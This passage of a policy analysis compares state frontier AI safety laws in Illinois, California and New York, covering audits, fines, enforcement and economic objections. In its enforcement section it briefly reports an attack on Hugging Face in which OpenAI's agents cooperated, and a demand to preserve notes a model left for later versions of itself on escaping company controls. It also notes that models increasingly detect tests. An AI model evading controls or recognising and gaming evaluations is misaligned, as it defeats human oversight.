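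In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied". If there were material deviations, the auditor must explain them and can recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has given senior staff the authority to carry out the requirements. The report must list the people involved, their methods and the kinds of information they reviewed, and the lead auditor signs it.

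The act does not define substantial compliance. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to running 40 tests before a release but runs 38. An emissions verifier might accept a 5% error, but the two missing tests could be the ones for biological weapons. The auditor would have to judge how much each test mattered, and another auditor might disagree.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state emergency management agency. Officials can request access to the report, but the developer can redact that version too, on the same grounds as its other published documents. Only the auditor and the developer are therefore certain to see the full text. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

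The act also exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from the Freedom of Information Act. Legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some unredacted copies, perhaps during a lawsuit. But officials would first have to suspect a problem, and the most useful evidence might be redacted.

The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, the same day as the framework duty, and the act sets no deadline for finishing the audit. A developer could probably hire its first auditor late in 2028 and publish no audit results until well into 2029.

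### Audits in New York and California

New York does not require an audit, according to Cooley's comparison of the three acts. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent to Illinois's audit requirement in either of the other states, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, treat the requirement as a significant step beyond both states' laws. New York does require a developer's framework to describe how it uses outside parties to assess risks, but this is not an audit duty.

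California has come close to requiring audits. *SB 1047* would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, and an early version of SB 53 contained a similar duty. But *SB 813* (2026), a July 2026 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, found that the state had still not enacted any requirement for independent audits of AI systems. It lists several other bills that lost their audit clauses before passing.

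The two bills that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 leave that unchanged. SB 813 lets the state recognise expert assessors, called independent verification organisations. By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must set out how assessors can apply, what qualifies them, and when the agency will suspend or remove them. An assessor must not be controlled by the company it assesses. It may charge market rates, but its fee may not depend on its findings.

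According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the law does not require any developer to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, also calls the framework voluntary. A company may still find an assessment useful if it is sued over harm from an AI system, because an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though it does not settle the case.

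An earlier draft would have created a seven-member commission to write a minimum standard for complying with state law and an advanced standard for safety. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have the expertise to judge AI in fields as different as health care, finance and transport. The final law instead has the agency identify existing standards, with help from working groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This avoids relying on seven people but removes the body that would have written the missing standards.

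AB 1405 regulates the auditors themselves. The agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct an audit of an AI company's compliance with state law without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the detailed rules, including these:

- an auditor may not evaluate its own work, such as a control it designed for the client;
- a person who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the client cannot work on it until 12 months after leaving;
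- the report must describe gaps in the evidence or access the auditor had, and anything within the audit's scope that it did not assess;
- the auditor must keep the evidence behind its results for at least ten years.

An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from accepting or negotiating for one only during the audit, so they could apply as soon as it ends.

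Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct. The agency may investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. It must instead refer complaints about licensed accountants and accounting firms to the state accountancy board. These accountants and firms can satisfy most of the independence and reporting rules by following their existing professional standards.

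California will therefore regulate AI auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire one. The registry opens a year after the Illinois audit duty begins. But audit firms that want to work in California will have to adopt stricter independence rules than Illinois requires, and may find it simpler to apply those rules to all their clients.

### Following the framework and being safe

An Illinois auditor decides whether a company did what its framework and the act required, not whether its model is safe. Suppose a framework allows release if a model answers fewer than 60% of a set of biology questions correctly. The auditor can confirm that staff ran the test, that the model scored 55%, and that the right executive approved the release. The company would pass the audit even if the framework used the wrong questions or set the threshold too high.

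A developer might also fail an audit without endangering anyone, for example by skipping a required test on a harmless model. The framework behind an audit therefore limits how informative the result can be.

Some proposals would have outsiders judge safety as well. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June 2026 that frontier models should be tested and audited much as aircraft are, and that regulators should block those that fail. Anthropic published a policy proposal at the same time with a milder form of outside review. Members of Congress Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan also released a draft bill in mid-2026 that included audits. The Assembly committee's analysis describes both.

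| | Illinois act | Anthropic's proposal | Obernolte and Trahan's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often | Every year | Regularly | Twice a year |
| What the outsider judges | Compliance with one section of the act | Quality of the developer's risk report and its conclusions about risk | Compliance, and whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |
| Guaranteed access | Necessary materials | Unredacted reports, the most capable models, answers to relevant questions | Unredacted materials, staff and records |
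| Who approves the outsider | No one | Possible licensing system | A federal centre |

Anthropic's proposal would also let the outside reviewer publish concerns about how the developer behaved during the review, subject to confidentiality. The Illinois act has the developer publish the results.

Outsiders with access can already check some of this. METR's researchers tested part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and examined how OpenAI's agents had cooperated in the Hugging Face attack. In both cases, specialists investigated a narrow subject. An auditor who has to cover a whole company in a few months will probably rely more on the company's own tests.

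Access matters because users can spot only some faults from the outside. The Assembly committee's analysis gives the example of Twitter's photo-cropping tool. Users noticed in 2020 that it favoured white faces over Black ones, and the company later confirmed this. Customers could not safely find out in this way whether a model helps people make pathogens.

Even a skilled assessor with full access would struggle to certify that a model is safe overall. Models can increasingly detect tests, and researchers have no settled way to turn test results into a probability of catastrophe. An assessor can report that a safeguard stopped 95 of 100 attacks, but not how many people will attack it or whether one will find a better method. For now, outsiders can verify particular claims about a model much more reliably than they can judge its total risk.

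### Whether the auditors have anything to audit against

Before the Illinois act passed, TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, another trade group, warned that Illinois had not yet established qualified evaluators and wanted the state to study the idea first, as Virginia and Connecticut had decided to do. Chamber of Progress, whose partners include Google, Apple and Amazon, also opposed the bill and called the result "all liability and no standards". Akerman's lawyers, who collected these objections, consider the concern substantial.

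Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois House, replied that "a developing robust ecosystem" of auditors already existed, including large international accounting firms. His reply addresses the complaint about who will do the audits better than the one about how they will be done. Accounting firms have long experience of checking internal controls, but their standards were not written for frontier AI. The act requires audits to be consistent with generally accepted standards and best practices but does not name any.

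The objection is weaker against the audit Illinois requires than against an audit of safety, because an auditor does not need a national standard to find out whether a company ran a test it had promised to run. Where a framework is vague, however, the auditor will have to decide what the promise meant. OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about what OpenAI had promised in the case of GPT-5.3-Codex, and an auditor would have faced the same ambiguous text.

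Legislators could also have waited too long to require audits. With only about a dozen companies to audit, and none legally required to hire an auditor, audit firms would have little reason to develop methods. A fixed date gives them clients and about 18 months to prepare. The risk is that the first audits may be poor, but the act does not let an auditor stop a release, so a poor audit would do more harm by falsely reassuring the public than by blocking a safe model.

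The industry is divided. OpenAI and Anthropic, which will have to pay for these audits, supported the Illinois bill throughout. In an earlier letter opposing AB 1405, TechNet, the CCIA and other business groups asked for professional rules on auditors' independence, competence and misconduct. The final version of AB 1405 includes much of what they asked for, though registering an auditor does not certify that the auditor is competent.

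### The size of the fines

California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million for each violation, according to Recording Law's *California AI Laws and Regulation (2026)* (2026). Illinois can impose up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The Illinois fine depends on the severity of the violation, so a court could impose much less. Governor Hochul announced the same two limits for New York when she signed the RAISE Act.

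The Illinois penalty covers a developer that:

- fails to publish or send a required document in the proper form;
- makes a prohibited false statement;
- fails to have the yearly audit;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to comply with its own framework.

The act does not explain how to count violations. Suppose a developer releases a model without a safeguard that its framework requires and leaves the safeguard off for 90 days. If a court treats this as one violation, the maximum is $1 million. If each day is a separate violation, the maximum becomes

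$1 million + (89 × $3 million) = $268 million

A court could also count by model. The same omission on three models might be three violations, with a maximum of $7 million.

Another part of the Illinois act supports the smaller totals. A developer that fails to file its ownership statement faces a fine of $1,000 "for each day" the statement is late. Legislators could have set a daily fine for breaking a safety framework too, but they did not. The state could argue that each new release or false statement is a separate violation, but it would be harder to split a single continuing failure into several violations.

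The emergency management agency can impose the daily fine itself after a hearing, the main exception to enforcement by the attorney general. A full year of daily fines would total only $365,000, plus any unpaid fees. The attorney general might be able to seek a further $1 million for failure to send a required document.

### Would $3 million deter anyone?

Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a source, that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year. For a company of that size, the highest fine for one violation would be

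$3 million ÷ $65 billion ≈ 0.005% of yearly revenue

A company with $65 billion in yearly revenue would take in $3 million, the highest fine for a single violation in Illinois or New York, in about 24 minutes. The European Union's AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the same company, 3% is $1.95 billion, or 650 times the highest fine for a single violation in either state.

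| Yearly revenue | $3 million as a share of revenue | Time needed to earn it | 3% of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.6% | 2.2 days | $15 million |
| $5 billion | 0.06% | 5.3 hours | $150 million |
| $65 billion | 0.005% | 24 minutes | $1.95 billion |

The European figure would be somewhat lower for a fast-growing company, because it is based on the previous financial year rather than the current pace of sales. The comparison also uses revenue, which can be large even when a company makes no profit. The gap remains large even after accounting for both points.

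A company deciding whether to obey would compare the cost of a safeguard with the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. Suppose finishing a safeguard would delay a release by a week and cost a $65 billion company 1% of that week's revenue, or $12.5 million. If the company had a one in four chance of being caught, the expected fine would be at most $750,000, and skipping the safeguard would be far cheaper. With a maximum fine of 3% of turnover, the expected fine could reach $487.5 million, and delaying the release would be cheaper.

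Under California's climate law, a company owes more for each additional tonne of emissions it fails to cover, but the frontier AI laws have no comparable unit. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act would both have allowed much larger penalties than the enacted laws do.

### What else a company might fear

A developer may worry more about the audit report than about the fine. Cooley's lawyers warn clients that the report could become a "roadmap" for regulators and evidence in later lawsuits. A developer would have a hard time defending itself before a jury if an auditor had documented that it broke a published safety promise.

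The Illinois act states that it creates no private right of action, so members of the public cannot sue under it. The attorney general also enforces the main penalties in the other two states. If a developer violates its framework but nobody is hurt, a worried customer or neighbour can complain to officials but cannot enforce the framework. The residents who sued Massachusetts under climate law were in a stronger position because they could ask a court to make the responsible agency do its job.

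The Illinois act leaves other legal duties and remedies in place, so an injured person could still sue a developer for negligence and cite its failure to follow its framework as evidence of carelessness. Akerman also considers it an open question whether private plaintiffs could use a violation to support a consumer protection claim. If courts allow that, the damages in one large case could far exceed $3 million. But such a case would usually come after the harm, and a developer might not have enough money to compensate the victims of a catastrophe.

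Safety staff in California can sue a developer for retaliation. The Illinois act also bans retaliation, but it does not allow private suits or list retaliation among the offences that carry its main penalty. An Illinois employee would probably have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which the new law preserves.

The Illinois act makes regulation of frontier models an exclusive power of the state, so cities such as Chicago could not pass their own ordinances with higher fines. A developer can avoid parts of the act by complying with a federal rule instead, if the state has designated that rule as equivalent and the rule requires independent audits. Akerman points out that Illinois could then penalise the developer for breaking the federal rule even if federal officials chose not to act.

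Reputation probably matters too, especially to companies that sell to banks and governments or want to raise money, though its effect is hard to measure. Anthropic publicly welcomed the Illinois act as a baseline for every leading developer, so failing its first audit would be embarrassing. A company that customers already regard as reckless would have less to lose.

### Enforcement so far

The largest joint action by states so far involved none of the three states that have enacted frontier safety laws. On 3 August 2026 the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other Republican attorneys general, including those of Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the breach of Hugging Face.

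The officials told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records. These covered the breach, earlier unauthorised intrusions, and any notes a model had written for later versions of itself on how to escape the company's controls. If OpenAI destroyed relevant records, a court could penalise it in a later lawsuit. The officials also demanded that OpenAI protect whistleblowers and stop testing its models' most advanced hacking abilities until it showed it could do so safely.

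The letter was a warning and did not itself start a lawsuit or impose a fine. The attorneys general wrote that OpenAI might have violated state and federal law, including consumer protection and data privacy statutes, but did not specify which provisions. Their demand to stop testing went further than anything the Illinois act's penalty clause provides for. Complying would also have had a drawback, because developers use such tests to find out whether a model is dangerous before releasing it.

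In California, Attorney General Rob Bonta's September investigation led to a lawsuit on 16 November, in which he chose claims for unfair competition and public nuisance. SB 53 was in force throughout the events at issue and only Bonta could seek its penalties, but no public case appears to have sought them so far. New York and Illinois could not have used their own acts because the relevant duties had not yet begun.

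The older laws have practical advantages for the state. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so 400 violations would match the $1 million maximum for one violation of SB 53. Courts have sometimes counted each misled customer as a separate violation, so the total could be very large for a product with millions of users. A nuisance claim also lets the state ask a judge to order changes at the company, whereas SB 53's penalty clause provides only for money.

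Bonta also does not have to prove that the breach was a critical safety incident. A state official had told legislators that it was not. But he must persuade a court that OpenAI misled the public and that its conduct created a public nuisance, a doctrine that courts developed long before AI. The unfair competition law also covers business practices that violate other statutes, so SB 53 could still matter in the case even though the caption does not mention it.

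## The objection that these laws harm the economy

A fine of $3 million would barely affect a leading developer, so the economic case against the state laws rests mostly on other harms. Trade groups and the Trump administration argue that such rules absorb money and staff, slow research, drive companies away and help China. The strength of each argument depends on the kind of duty. A reporting rule takes up staff time, whereas a release ban can keep a finished product off the market and a cap on training can stop a company from building one.

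### The cost of complying

In testimony against Illinois's SB 315, NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet companies, argued that money developers spend on auditors and regulatory staff cannot go toward improving AI or making it safer. It also argued that investors could not estimate the expense because the bill did not define the audit's method, though it offered no estimate of its own.

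California's fiscal analysts estimated SB 53's costs to the state but not to developers. According to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill's final text, handling incident reports and risk summaries might cost Cal OES in the low millions of dollars a year. The Department of Technology might need hundreds of thousands of dollars for its yearly review, and the Department of Justice might need at least the low hundreds of thousands if it hired enforcement staff.

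An earlier version of the bill would have sent incident reports and audit summaries to the attorney general. Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) put the Department of Justice's costs under that version at about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year afterwards, for eight staff and outside consultants. The department supplied those figures and was asking for the money, so it had little reason to underestimate. In New York and Illinois, large developers pay a share of the regulator's costs in addition to their own.

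There appears to be no sound public estimate of what any of the three acts costs a company. The closest comparison is a reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed under President Biden's 2023 executive order. It would have required companies with very large models or computing clusters to notify the department every quarter and answer its follow-up questions within 30 days. Officials expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and estimated that compliance would take 5,000 hours a year in total. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), an analysis published by a free-market think tank, divides that total by 15 to get 333 hours per company. If the rule had covered only five companies, the same total would have meant 1,000 hours each.

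Three business groups told the department that 5,000 hours was far too low. Peko Wan, chief executive of the cryptocurrency payments company Pundi X, told a trade publication that a company might spend between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. Rinehart does not report how she reached that range. He also asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer and estimate the hours for the first year. ChatGPT's answer was 280, Grok's 380 and Claude's 1,140. These are guesses, and Rinehart calls all such estimates "heroic".

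Official estimates can also be badly wrong. Rinehart cites a 2018 federal review of 200 paperwork estimates, which found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

The state laws will probably cost more than the proposed federal rule, because that rule did not require a safety framework or a yearly audit. The last row of this table is an invented budget for 12 full-time staff at $250,000 each and a $2 million audit.

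| Basis of the estimate | Yearly cost | Share of $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 333 hours at a lawyer's wage of $101 an hour | $34,000 | 0.007% |
| 1,140 hours at a consultant's rate of $148 an hour | $169,000 | 0.03% |
| Wan's upper figure | $815,500 | 0.16% |
| Invented budget for staff and an audit | $5 million | 1% |

A $5 million compliance budget is less than 0.01% of revenue for a company with $65 billion in revenue. A company just above the $500 million revenue threshold might be losing money and would notice an extra cost of 1% of revenue. But it would have spent about $140 million on computing to train a frontier model, and the compliance budget would add about 4% to that.

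Much of the spending these laws require isn't new. Anthropic told California's legislature that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. This weakens the cost objection, but it also reduces the law's benefit, because if a company would have written a safety framework anyway, the law mainly makes the framework harder to abandon.

The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet warned that criminals or foreign governments could steal the risk summaries that developers send to Cal OES. They also objected to a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error, and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation. That much time would be reasonable for a late report, but it makes less sense for a missing safeguard, because a company cannot undo what people did with its model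 in the meantime.

### Slower research and releases

Delaying a model can cost a company far more than compliance paperwork. Suppose a new model would bring in $5 billion a year, and a licensing agency takes three months to approve it. The company loses or postpones $1.25 billion in sales, which is 250 times the hypothetical compliance budget. Users also go without the model for those three months. This is a serious argument against licences and open-ended pauses, including the pause in Senator Sanders's federal bill.

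This objection is much weaker against the three state acts because none of them makes a company wait for approval. A company's safety framework may require tests that take weeks, but the company decides which tests to commit to.

NetChoice also criticized a clause that would have barred the release of models posing an "unreasonable catastrophic risk". It asked whether a 0.1% or 0.01% chance would be reasonable. That is a fair question about such a ban, but Illinois did not enact one.

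According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, the most demanding state bills have failed, while more modest ones that resemble companies' existing practice have passed. SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut down their models, but the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan do not. Nobody has therefore observed what a release ban or a shutdown duty would cost, so both sides have to rely on forecasts.

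### Moving out of the state

NetChoice predicted that developers, researchers and investors would favour states with clearer rules or none, and that Illinois would lose well-paid jobs. Economists have studied the same problem in climate policy. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of economic research, describes work by Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan on the American cement industry, which has some competitors outside the regulated area. When only some producers must pay for their emissions, buyers shift to the others, and total pollution can rise.

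Suppose a regulated plant makes cement for $100 a tonne and emits 0.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of cement. A plant abroad delivers cement for $110 and emits 0.9 tonnes. If the regulated plant must pay $20 per tonne of carbon dioxide, its cost rises to $116 and customers buy from abroad, so the plant loses its business and emissions rise by 12.5%. Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan found that regulators could do much better by basing a plant's permits on its production or emissions, which partly offsets the incentive to cut output at home.

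AI training could move out of state more easily than cement production. Cement is heavy and expensive to ship, but a developer can rent chips in another state and send the finished model back over the internet at almost no cost. If California capped training runs at 10^27 operations, a developer could do a larger run in Nevada. Californians would face the same risk from the model, and their state would have lost the investment.

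A duty that applies to offering a model in a state is much harder to escape, because a company would have to give up its customers there to avoid it. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) interprets all three acts as covering any developer whose models people in those states can use, though California's and Illinois's are less explicit about this than New York's.

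The three states have about a fifth of the country's population. A hypothetical developer with $500 million in revenue might earn $75 million of it there and keep a fifth of that as profit. If it stopped selling in those states, it would give up $15 million a year in profit to save $5 million in compliance costs. A company might still expand elsewhere out of fear that stricter laws will follow, but NetChoice gave no example of a developer that had done so.

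California's emissions cap covers imported electricity in a similar way. *Integrating electricity markets* (2018), a study of power trading in the western United States, estimates that more trade with California would still reduce carbon dioxide emissions overall, which suggests little leakage. But it cites two 2017 papers suggesting that leakage may be an important problem for California.

### Start-ups and open models

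A fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. A $5 million compliance budget would take half the revenue of a firm that earns $10 million. NetChoice argued that start-ups would suffer more than large incumbents.

The laws' compute and revenue thresholds address most of this objection. *SB 53 FAQs*, a guide to an earlier draft of the bill, estimates that a training run at the compute threshold costs in the high tens of millions of dollars, too much for an early-stage start-up. California's legislators also raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million shortly before the bill passed. With a hypothetical compliance budget of $5 million, a company just over the threshold would spend about 1% of its revenue on compliance instead of 5%.

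The revenue threshold does create an odd incentive to stay below it. A developer with $499 million in revenue that earns another $2 million takes on a $5 million yearly cost. A slow-growing company might limit its growth to avoid that cost, but one that doubles its sales every year hardly would.

In California, business groups complained that the law was too lenient on small companies. The Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet pointed out that small entities such as DeepSeek can build influential and potentially risky models, and quoted the governor's expert group, which had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size. Their point about safety has merit, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that these laws crush start-ups, since covering small developers would increase their costs.

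Developers of open models worry about being held responsible for versions that others have modified, since anyone can modify a model once its weights are published. The same groups wanted SB 53 to make clear that a developer's obligations end when an unaffiliated party has substantially changed its model. The act does not state this explicitly, which leaves some legal uncertainty, but the burden should be modest because the framework and reports mostly concern the developer's own models and decisions. A release ban would hurt open models far more. A developer cannot recall published weights, so it would need to be confident about the risk before release, whereas a company that sells access to its model can add a safeguard later.

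### Why OpenAI and Anthropic backed the laws

*Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 315, although they are among the companies with the most to pay, and that NetChoice, CCIA and Chamber of Progress opposed it. OpenAI called the bill "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country", Mondaq reports, and on the day the Illinois House passed it, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to meet all three states' requirements.

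This support makes some people suspicious. *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, cites comments Facebook founder Mark Zuckerberg made in 2018, when Congress was considering social media rules. He said that complying with more rules was something "a larger company like ours inherently just has the resources to go do", and that a smaller company might find it harder.

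The revenue threshold weakens this suspicion but doesn't remove it. A start-up with $50 million in revenue has only the light duties, so OpenAI cannot use the audit to keep it out of the market. The rivals most affected by the cost would be frontier developers with revenue between $500 million and a few billion dollars, and there are few of them.

Anthropic gave another reason in its letter on SB 53, warning that without the law, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. A company that already pays for safety tests gains when its large rivals have to publish theirs. This motive is also self-interested, but it does not depend on shutting out small firms.

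Better evidence supports a different suspicion, that industry pressure kept the laws weak. Late amendments to SB 53 removed audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and took internal risk assessments out of public view. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights reports that New York dropped its audit requirement after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

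Illinois kept its audit requirement but changed the details. Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency, Senate Republicans and the group Secure AI were among those who requested or recommended changes, according to WTTW's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. One amendment moved the bill's deadline from 2027 to 2028. Others clarified who could carry out an audit and what it should include, which probably made the bill stronger. WTTW does not attribute particular changes to Anthropic, so the company's role could have been helpful, self-serving or both.

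### Different rules in different states

Companies also fear having to satisfy 50 regulators. The first three acts already differ in small ways. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York's 72-hour deadline depends on a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. The differences could grow as New York's regulator adds its own rules, and CSIS lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

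For now, a developer can satisfy all three states by writing one framework and following the strictest version of each rule. If this shared work cost $5 million and each state's own forms and legal advice added $100,000, complying in three states would cost $5.3 million and complying in all 50 would cost $10 million. A new state law adds much less to companies' costs when it copies an existing law than when it sets different requirements.

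The problem would be worse if states contradicted each other, for example if one required developers to publish test results that another required them to keep secret. A company could not comply with both by following the stricter rule. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes clauses on equivalent federal standards, but these do little to reconcile the states' laws until such standards exist.

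### Competition with China

The strongest version of this argument assumes that military and economic power will depend on the most advanced AI. If American developers lead by only a few months, even a short delay could let Chinese companies overtake them, and California's laws will not slow China down. The Trump administration has built its AI policy around winning this race. Its July 2025 action plan calls for removing "red tape and onerous regulation" and recommends limiting AI funding to states whose rules might make that funding less effective, according to CSIS.

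The objection is strong against a cap on training, because American companies would have to stop at the limit while Chinese ones could continue. A cap would therefore need an agreement with China or some other way to slow Chinese developers. The objection is much weaker against reporting duties. Spending a few million dollars and assigning a dozen staff to compliance is unlikely to set a large developer back by months. Foreign rivals can read the published frameworks, apart from any redacted trade secrets, but a stolen model would help them far more.

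Some conservatives make the same distinction. Blaze Media's *The next fight over freedom will run through AI models* (2026) agrees that China would benefit if the United States crippled its own companies, but defends a Republican-sponsored transparency bill in Utah that the White House reportedly opposed. The federal government has also restricted American developers when it saw a danger. CSIS reports that in June 2026 it blocked people who are not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Losing foreign customers costs a company much more than writing a safety framework.

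### What happened with California's climate law

Opponents of AB 32 similarly predicted lost jobs and departing companies. The forecasts varied widely, and several came from groups with a stake in the result.

| Forecast | Who produced or requested it | Predicted effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping plan analysis | California's air board, which wrote the plan | Nearly $16 billion a year in net savings | Probably overstated jobs |
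| Study by Varshney and Tootelian | California Small Business Roundtable | $183 billion a year in lost small-business output | Serious faults in data and method |
| Study by the Brattle Group, a consulting firm | Union of Concerned Scientists, which supported AB 32 | Small and manageable effect on small businesses | Relied partly on case studies of single businesses |

*LAO's Critique of the AB 32 Scoping Plan Economic Analysis* (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2009) includes the air board's figure, which covers 31 measures. The savings went to businesses and households as a whole, so some of them could still have lost money.

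In *New Study Finds AB 32 Scoping Plan Imposes Staggering Costs*, Varshney and Tootelian estimated that the plan would cost each small business $49,691. They first estimated what consumers would pay for housing, transport, natural gas, electricity and food, then calculated the knock-on losses. ENR's *Small Businesses Face $50,000 Cost From State Implementation of AB 32* quotes Varshney as predicting nearly 1.1 million lost jobs. A loss of $183 billion would have been almost a tenth of California's economy, then worth roughly $1.9 trillion a year, which is comparable to a severe depression.

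California's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office (2010) found major problems in the study's data, methods and analysis and called its main findings unreliable. Two critics who had each analysed the study's projections complained in the Los Angeles Times article *A flawed cost/benefit study of a greener California* that opponents of the law kept citing those projections anyway. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Economic Impact of AB 32 on California Small Business* presents the Brattle study's milder result, which assumes that small businesses do nothing to save energy.

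The Analyst did not accept the air board's optimism either. It expected a net loss of jobs in the near term, according to Los Angeles Times' *California global warming law may lead to job losses, report says*. Los Angeles Times' *California's global warming law could cause businesses to flee state, report says* describes its warning that aluminium, chemical and steel producers might move to states with lower costs. When the board updated its forecast in 2010, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2010) found the new version improved but still flawed.

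Voters had to decide between these claims in November 2010. Proposition 23 would have suspended AB 32 until unemployment in California stayed at or below 5.5% for a full year. That had happened only three times in the previous 30 years, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *California's Proposition 23*, and unemployment was then above 12%. The group reports that Valero and Tesoro, two Texas oil companies that each owned refineries in California, provided more than $4.5 million, most of the campaign's money.

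The ballot summary in the California Secretary of State's *Official Voter Information Guide* predicted that suspending AB 32 would probably produce a "modest net increase" in economic activity. This neutral forecast implied that the law would reduce economic activity, but only modestly. Voters rejected the proposition by about 62% to 38%.

California then met its 2020 emissions target four years early, and unemployment fell to about 4% by 2019. Those results are hard to reconcile with a permanent loss of a tenth of the economy. But the state was also recovering from a deep recession, so AB 32 may still have slowed growth.

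*Study Of German Manufacturing Firms* (2021) makes a more careful comparison, between manufacturers inside the European Union's carbon market and firms outside it. In the market's second phase (2008 to 2012), the regulated firms reduced their emissions by 25 to 28 percentage points more than the others. The difference in employment ranged from about −2% to +1%, and the value of the regulated firms' output grew by 4% to 7% more. Part of that growth may reflect higher prices instead of more production. Governments also gave companies most of their allowances free in those years, so the result is weak evidence of what a much stricter cap would do.

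AB 32's record is fairly reassuring for the existing AI laws. It raised fuel and power costs and limited total emissions from large industries, yet the worst forecasts did not come true. SB 53 requires documents from a handful of companies and does not limit prices or output.

The evidence from California's carbon market is weaker when applied to a binding limit on AI. A cement company that exceeds its free allowances can buy more, and California later added measures to contain the price. A developer facing a release ban cannot buy its way out. AI training is also easier to move than a cement plant, and an AI product may be out of date within a year, while cement changes slowly. A cap on AI would also prevent some drugs, software or discoveries that nobody can list in advance, so a study of costs would probably miss part of the loss.

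### What the laws might prevent

A full calculation also needs the harm that the laws avoid. Suppose, with invented figures, that a dozen large developers each spend $5 million a year on compliance and the three states together spend $15 million. The total is $75 million, and the laws are worth the money if

reduction in the yearly probability of a catastrophe × damage from the catastrophe > $75 million

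| Damage from the catastrophe | Reduction in yearly probability needed |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 7.5 percentage points |
| $10 billion | 0.75 percentage points |
| $100 billion | 0.075 percentage points |
| $1 trillion | 0.0075 percentage points |

If a disaster caused $1 billion in damage, the minimum in the statutory definition, the laws would have to prevent an implausibly large amount of risk to justify their cost. For a trillion-dollar disaster, they would only have to lower the yearly probability by about 1 in 13,000. People who agree on every compliance cost could still disagree about the laws, because the $75 million will seem wasted to someone who thinks such disasters are science fiction and well spent to someone who puts the yearly chance at 1%.

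People who agree about the danger can still disagree about how much a safety framework reduces it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the effectiveness of these frameworks as uncertain. Few outsiders have assessed whether companies follow them, partly because most frameworks are recent and little information is public.

The laws may also produce useful evidence, a benefit that the table leaves out. *Trust but Verify*, which Ziosi (2026) wrote with Scott Singer and others for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may lock in policies that don't work, and if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. Reporting duties are a way to gather evidence in the meantime. On this view, SB 53 could be worth its cost even if it never directly stops an attack, provided officials learn enough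 from it to write a better law or avoid a worse one. The benefit depends on companies reporting useful information and on officials acting on it.

The same calculation is much less favourable to heavier rules. If a cap on training cost the economy $20 billion a year, it would have to cut the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe by two percentage points to break even. A person could reasonably support the reporting duties and oppose the cap without changing their beliefs about the danger.

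## Federal preemption and constitutional limits

Congress can preempt a state AI law, and courts can strike it down, even if the law is worth having. A cap on training is more vulnerable than a reporting duty under the Commerce Clause, which limits how heavily states can burden interstate trade, because a cap burdens companies far more. But the First Amendment threatens reporting duties more than caps, and the leading federal bill, as introduced in July 2026, would block state reporting duties without mentioning caps.

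### The ten-year moratorium

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Congress can list the state laws it wants to displace, and courts can also find a conflict that Congress did not mention.

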